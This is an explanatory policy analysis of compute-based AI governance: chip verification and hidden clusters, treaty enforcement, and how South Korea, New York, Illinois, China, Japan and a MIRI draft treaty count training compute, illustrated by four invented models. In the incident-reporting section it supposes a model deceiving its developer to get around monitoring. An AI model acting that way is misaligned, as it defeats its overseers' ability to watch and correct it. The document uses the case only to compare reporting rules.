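In a July 2026 comparison of verification methods, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: stopping prohibited training in known facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political obstacles.

They think existing methods are enough for the first task. Inspectors can combine cameras, power readings and repeated workloads, and if doubts remain they can cut power to the whole building. This is convincing if inspectors have access, but it assumes that a state which has agreed to inspections will still let someone switch off its most valuable data centres.

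Automatic controls on the chips could eventually replace some inspectors. Aguirre describes a way to confirm where a chip is by timing its reply to an encrypted message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. A chip could also stop working once it had used up a licensed amount of computation. Aguirre argues that current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around them and think secure versions are two to five years away, so their agreement begins with inspectors on site. Their assumption is safer for a treaty between rivals, since each government would have the skill and the motive to break the controls.

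Tracking new chips looks feasible too, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could halt production at any plant that refused monitoring. A factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed today.

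Finding chips that owners already have is much harder. Epoch AI located facilities holding just 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

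Satellites can reliably identify a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size but none of the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

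How much this matters depends on the ban's compute limit. The table shows how long a hidden cluster running at 40 percent of peak speed would take to reach each limit.

| H100s in the cluster | Can outsiders find it if nobody conceals it? | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
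| 1,000 | Much harder | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | Hardly | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Satellites and power records might be enough to verify Aguirre's training cap for now, because any cluster small enough to escape detection would take years to reach it. They would not be enough to verify the MIRI ban, because a thousand chips could exceed its limit within a month. The lower limit is safer if dangerous models need less compute than expected, but far fewer hidden chips would be enough to break it.

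Deliberate concealment weakens both. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a state could conceivably hide even 100,000 H100s, although it would be difficult. Newer chips make concealment easier because they fit the same computing power into smaller buildings. But the 10,000-chip figure comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Scher and colleagues had reached a similar view of detection. They considered clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, were unsure about 1,000, and expected their 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce. Their plan for small clusters relies on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Those methods depend on people talking, so they should work better against a company with hundreds of employees than against a small military unit.

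### Better algorithms

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, then in a little over four years 10^22 FLOP would be enough to do what takes 10^24 today. Sixteen unregistered chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

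*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than before. This seems sensible for a threshold that triggers scrutiny, but a ban on training above a falling limit soon becomes unenforceable, because inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers.

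This is why MIRI would restrict the research itself, which it admits is controversial and "normally a bad idea". It argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and employment records, much as an international centre gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work in the 1990s. The comparison is weaker than MIRI suggests, because nuclear scientists needed rare materials to test a design, while someone with a new training method can try it on a small legal cluster and email it abroad.

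Aguirre accepts that better algorithms might make a compute cap irrelevant. He thinks the cap would still give governments time to develop rules based on capability.

### States that cheat or stay out

A pause by one country would mostly help its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore insist that an agreement include both the United States and China, with export controls and sanctions against states that refuse to join.

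As a last resort, the agreement authorizes cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that a treaty gives them other options first. This may be true, and the threat of attack could deter a small state, but it is much less credible between two nuclear powers, the members that matter most.

A related weakness is that the Executive Council approves short-notice inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The proposed safeguard is that each country would also use its own intelligence agencies. That would help it discover cheating, but the other members would still have no collective way to stop the cheating.

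A government could also expel the inspectors. A registered data centre with 100,000 H100s could then exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit on training in seven hours, though building superintelligence would presumably take far longer. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy the chips, since a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild its industry. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believe monitoring can work.

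No known negotiation is heading toward such an agreement, and MIRI says the political will for one does not exist. It therefore proposes starting with smaller steps, such as joint promises not to use AI against critical infrastructure, secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. The new US-China channel for AI incidents resembles the proposed communication channels.

### Who would hold the power?

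A system that tracks chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

That reply works better against critics who worry about AI companies than against those who worry about governments. Under the agreement, a Brazilian or Nigerian university could not train a model above 10^22 FLOP without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Other countries could join the Executive Council only if its existing members agreed. Many governments might reasonably ask why the two states most responsible for the race should supervise everyone else.

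Aguirre proposes a less intrusive design in which chip companies would enforce the caps through their hardware. Overseers would see how much computation a customer used but not the customer's data or models. He concedes that this looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation" at the national level. His method could require several independent authorities to approve a licence, which would make it harder for one government to abuse the system.

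### The benefits people would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets, possibly for decades. But they argue that people could keep using existing models and developers could still build specialized systems for uses such as medical diagnosis. Aguirre also argues that controllable "Tool AI" could provide most of what people want without AGI. Miotti adds a promise that member states will share the benefits of safe AI.

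These replies address only part of the loss. A hospital might get a better system for reading scans, but nobody could train a better general model to help with the many tasks that no specialized system covers. Aguirre's cap is higher than MIRI's, so less of this benefit would be lost.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is without a treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the loss, and that governments regulate nuclear power to prevent far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, though most respondents put the chance lower. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would find the conditional treaty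 easier to defend, because it stops a project only when the institutes are not satisfied that it is safe.

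## Would the same model be regulated everywhere?

The same model would face different rules in different places. A company with $20 billion in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have the full set of duties in New York and Illinois, and possibly none in South Korea. In China and Japan it would have the same obligations as the maker of a small chatbot, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban the training run. Most of this variation comes from the conditions attached to each threshold, but for a model close to 10^26 FLOP, the outcome could depend on how each law counts operations.

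### How the laws count

| | South Korea | New York (2026) and Illinois | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 10^26 | More than 10^26 | Above 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count, under the draft notice | Count, under the acts | Separate limit of 10^23 for further training of older models |
| Integer operations | Not mentioned | Count | Actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |
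| Generating training data | Possibly counts | Probably doesn't count | Unconfirmed |
| Who does the sum | Developer | Developer | Developer's government, which reports an estimate |
| Who can check it | Science ministry | State officials, but no routine check | Inspectors on site |

"At least" and "more than" a threshold differ by a single operation, and no developer knows its total that precisely. Even careful readers mix the two up. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the Korean test as "at or above" the threshold in a footnote and "above" it in the main text, while the International Trade Administration uses "exceeding".

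Integer operations also matter little for now, because developers mostly train in floating-point formats. If that changed, a developer could argue that a Korean threshold expressed in FLOP does not count its integer operations. The New York and Illinois thresholds include them.

The laws are largely consistent in counting compute used for training after the first run. New York and Illinois explicitly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. South Korea's draft notice, in BSA's translation, counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", which is broad enough to include reinforcement learning.

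Computation used to generate training data is harder to classify. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, partly on 10 trillion tokens generated by an older model with a trillion parameters. Generating that text took another 2 × 10^25 operations. In South Korea, the ministry could count these as training-related computation, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. New York and Illinois count the training run and later modifications of the model, so the total there would probably stay at 9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

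The boundary between training and data generation is also easy to blur. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the computation used for those attempts is naturally part of its training. If the developer then trains its next model on the best attempts, the same computation looks like data generation for the next model, and New York would probably not count it towards that model's total.

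South Korea's rule can be narrower than New York's. The draft Korean notice lets a developer exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities, but doesn't define that phrase. Suppose a training run uses 1.05 × 10^26 operations, but 8 × 10^24 of them are lost when the developer discards a faulty stretch and resumes from an earlier copy of the model. The Korean total could fall to 9.7 × 10^25. New York has no such exclusion, so the developer would be unwise to subtract anything there.

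In South Korea, New York and Illinois, nobody outside the company routinely checks these sums. Only the MIRI draft would have inspectors do so.

### Who can change the number

| Text | Who can change the threshold | Who can change the counting rules | Has the threshold changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The president, by decree | The science minister, by notice | No |
| New York | The legislature | The legislature, and perhaps the regulator | No |
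| Illinois | The legislature | The legislature | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The treaty's agency proposes, and the US and China can each veto | Unconfirmed | Not in force |

South Korea's president signed the decree containing the 10^26 figure on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The government approved a revised decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The revision kept the 10^26 figure, although the government can evidently amend the decree within six months.

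These statutes have changed faster than statutes are expected to. The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists two sets of amendments made to the Korean act before it took effect. New York's legislature replaced its act within ten months of passing it, but kept the 10^26 threshold. Legislatures can evidently revise a threshold in time if they care about it, though they may care less once the law is a few years old and the subject is no longer in the news.

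An official who can't change the compute threshold may still be able to change what counts toward it. If South Korea's minister decided that generated training data counts, the model in the example above would come within reach of the rule without any change to the decree. New York's regulator may have some of the same power. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act, whereas California's law gives its agency no such broad authority. That power would plausibly cover a rule on how to count generated data, but it would not cover a rule replacing 10^26 with another figure.

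### Four invented models

Suppose four developers each train a new model and offer it to the public as a chatbot everywhere:

- Model A uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has $20 billion in annual revenue.
- Model B uses the same compute, but its developer is a start-up with almost no revenue.
- Model C uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer has $200 million in revenue.
- Model D uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer distilled it from a frontier model at a compute cost of $10 million.

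The table treats every text as if it were fully in effect, including New York's 2025 act, which never was, and the MIRI treaty, which no government has adopted. "Unsettled" marks results that depend on how officials or courts read the text.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Unsettled: all safety duties or none | Unsettled, as for A | No safety duties | No safety duties |
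| New York, 2025 act | All duties | All duties | None | All duties if the developer had spent over $100 million on frontier models, otherwise none |
| New York, 2026 act | All duties | Lighter duties | None | Probably none; unsettled if made by cutting down a larger model |
| Illinois | All duties, including audits | Lighter duties | None | Probably none; unsettled as in New York |
| China | Filing before launch | Filing before launch | Filing before launch | Filing before launch |
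| Japan | Duty to cooperate with government measures | Same | Same | Same |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training banned | Training banned | Training banned | Training banned |

China, Japan and the treaty treat all four models alike, but for different reasons. China's filing requirement depends on whether a model is launched publicly, Japan's duty applies to any business that develops or uses AI, and the treaty's limit is so low that even model D uses five times the compute it allows. Only the Korean and American texts treat the large models differently from the small ones, and only the 2026 New York act and the Illinois act treat A differently from B.

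Japan does have softer rules that might distinguish between models A and B. Its AI business guidelines of March 2026 include a part for companies involved with "advanced AI systems", which presumably covers both models. Japan has also adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the code mentions model size.

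**Model A in South Korea.** Model A has twice the compute the Korean threshold requires, but it is unclear whether the safety duties apply. They also depend on two other conditions, one about state-of-the-art technology and one about grave risk. 김 reported that in January 2026 Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's AI policy chief, said the ministry would judge models on several conditions together, including compute and level of technology.

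The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, went further in a social media post after the Act took effect. He wrote that the safety duties were meant for a sudden arrival of superintelligence, which no frontier company had reached, and that no "superintelligent AI" with about 10^26 operations existed (김's report has the Korean text). This could mean either that no model had used that much compute, which public estimates contradict, or that such models existed but weren't superintelligent. On the second reading, model A would escape the duties, however much compute it used, until somebody decided it was superintelligent. That word isn't in any of the decree's three conditions, so a later minister could easily take a stricter view. Ryu also said that such AI could arrive at any time.

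**The start-up.** Models A and B could have identical parameters. New York's 2025 act would have treated them the same way because it used a threshold for computing costs. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the example price used earlier for New York, either training run would cost about $208 million, well over the act's $100 million threshold. The price would have to fall below 72 cents per chip-hour for the models to fall under that threshold.

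Under the 2026 act, the start-up has only the lighter duties, and the act sets no fine for breaching them. This is hard to justify by risk, since an inexperienced company with one enormous model and little money for security may well be more dangerous than an established one. It is easier to justify by cost, because large developers must pay a share of the New York regulator's operating expenses and renew their disclosure statements every two years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the start-up is exempt from both requirements.

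South Korea has no revenue test. If the ministry decided that model A met the conditions, model B would meet them too. The start-up would then need an assessment team independent of its developers and business staff, which a company with 30 employees would struggle to find.

Model D, the distilled model, uses about as much compute as Scher and colleagues estimate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they count among the near-frontier models of 2025. A model of this size falls far below all of the 10^26 thresholds if only its own compute is counted.

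Under its distillation clause, New York's 2025 act would have covered model D if a leading laboratory had distilled it from its own frontier model, but not if a newcomer had distilled an identical model from a rival's.

The result also depended on chip prices. On the chips in the earlier example, a $10 million bill for model D works out to about $2.88 per chip-hour. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the same training would cost $5.2 million, just above the clause's $5 million minimum. At 90 cents, it would cost $3.1 million and fall outside the clause. Any part of the $10 million spent on obtaining the larger model's outputs probably wouldn't count toward the cost of the final training run.

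Under the 2026 act, model D might be covered, but only if its developer made it by cutting down the larger model and had to count that model's operations too. The same argument could be made in Illinois, and perhaps in South Korea, where compute is counted cumulatively. A version trained only on the larger model's outputs might perform equally well but would almost certainly not be covered.

Model C shows how much a tenfold difference in thresholds matters. Its developer has no frontier duties in New York or Illinois, but if it also sells the model in the EU, the model is presumed to pose systemic risk there.

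### Releasing one model worldwide

A developer can choose where and when to sell a model, but it can't lower the model's training compute for one jurisdiction without training a different model. It therefore makes sense to count the compute once, by the broadest method, and to record pre-training, later training, data generation and discarded work separately. If the total is less than 10^26, the developer is below the threshold in South Korea, New York and Illinois. If the total exceeds 10^26 only when certain entries are included, the legal question is whether each jurisdiction counts those entries.

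The duties begin at different times. New York's can start with the training run, China's two-month review must finish before launch, and a South Korean filing could easily come after release. A company that wants to release everywhere on the same day therefore has to apply in China first.

Incident reports will probably cause more trouble than the thresholds. A company could follow South Korea's 24-hour deadline everywhere, but the laws also define incidents differently. In BSA's translation, the Korean draft covers cases in which a malfunction or something similar causes a risk to life, body or fundamental rights to be "actually realized", or causes serious harm to public safety.

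Suppose model A deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody is hurt. New York requires a report if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, while South Korea probably does not require one. If the model instead leaks thousands of patients' records, the leak alone would not meet New York's definition, but Eichen lists unintended exposure of personal data among South Korea's incidents. BSA wants South Korea to let companies rely on their existing incident procedures, such as those based on the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. This would save work on investigation and follow-up, but companies would still have to decide whether to report in each country.

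A developer can also have obligations in a country whose compute threshold its model doesn't meet. According to Eichen, South Korea requires a foreign AI company with no local address to appoint a representative if it meets any of three tests, one of which is revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $6.8 million). Model C's developer would probably need a representative, despite having no safety duties there. The start-up behind model B would not, unless it had a million daily users in South Korea.

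The rules for the developer's customers also differ. In New York, a company that only hosts someone else's model or builds an application on it is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In China, a public app that calls a filed model must register with the local office. In South Korea, a customer can take on the developer's duties by modifying a covered system. One of Eichen's examples of such a modification is changing the deployment environment in a way that expands the system's use. A developer that publishes its weights may want to warn Korean customers about this.

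A company that finds the duties too heavy in China or South Korea should be able to avoid them by staying out of the market, because both countries' rules depend on users there. The same may be true in New York, since Davis Wright Tremaine read the state's act as applying to developers that make their models available there. Staying out of a market wouldn't help under the MIRI treaty, because its ban applies to the training run, whether or not anyone releases the model.
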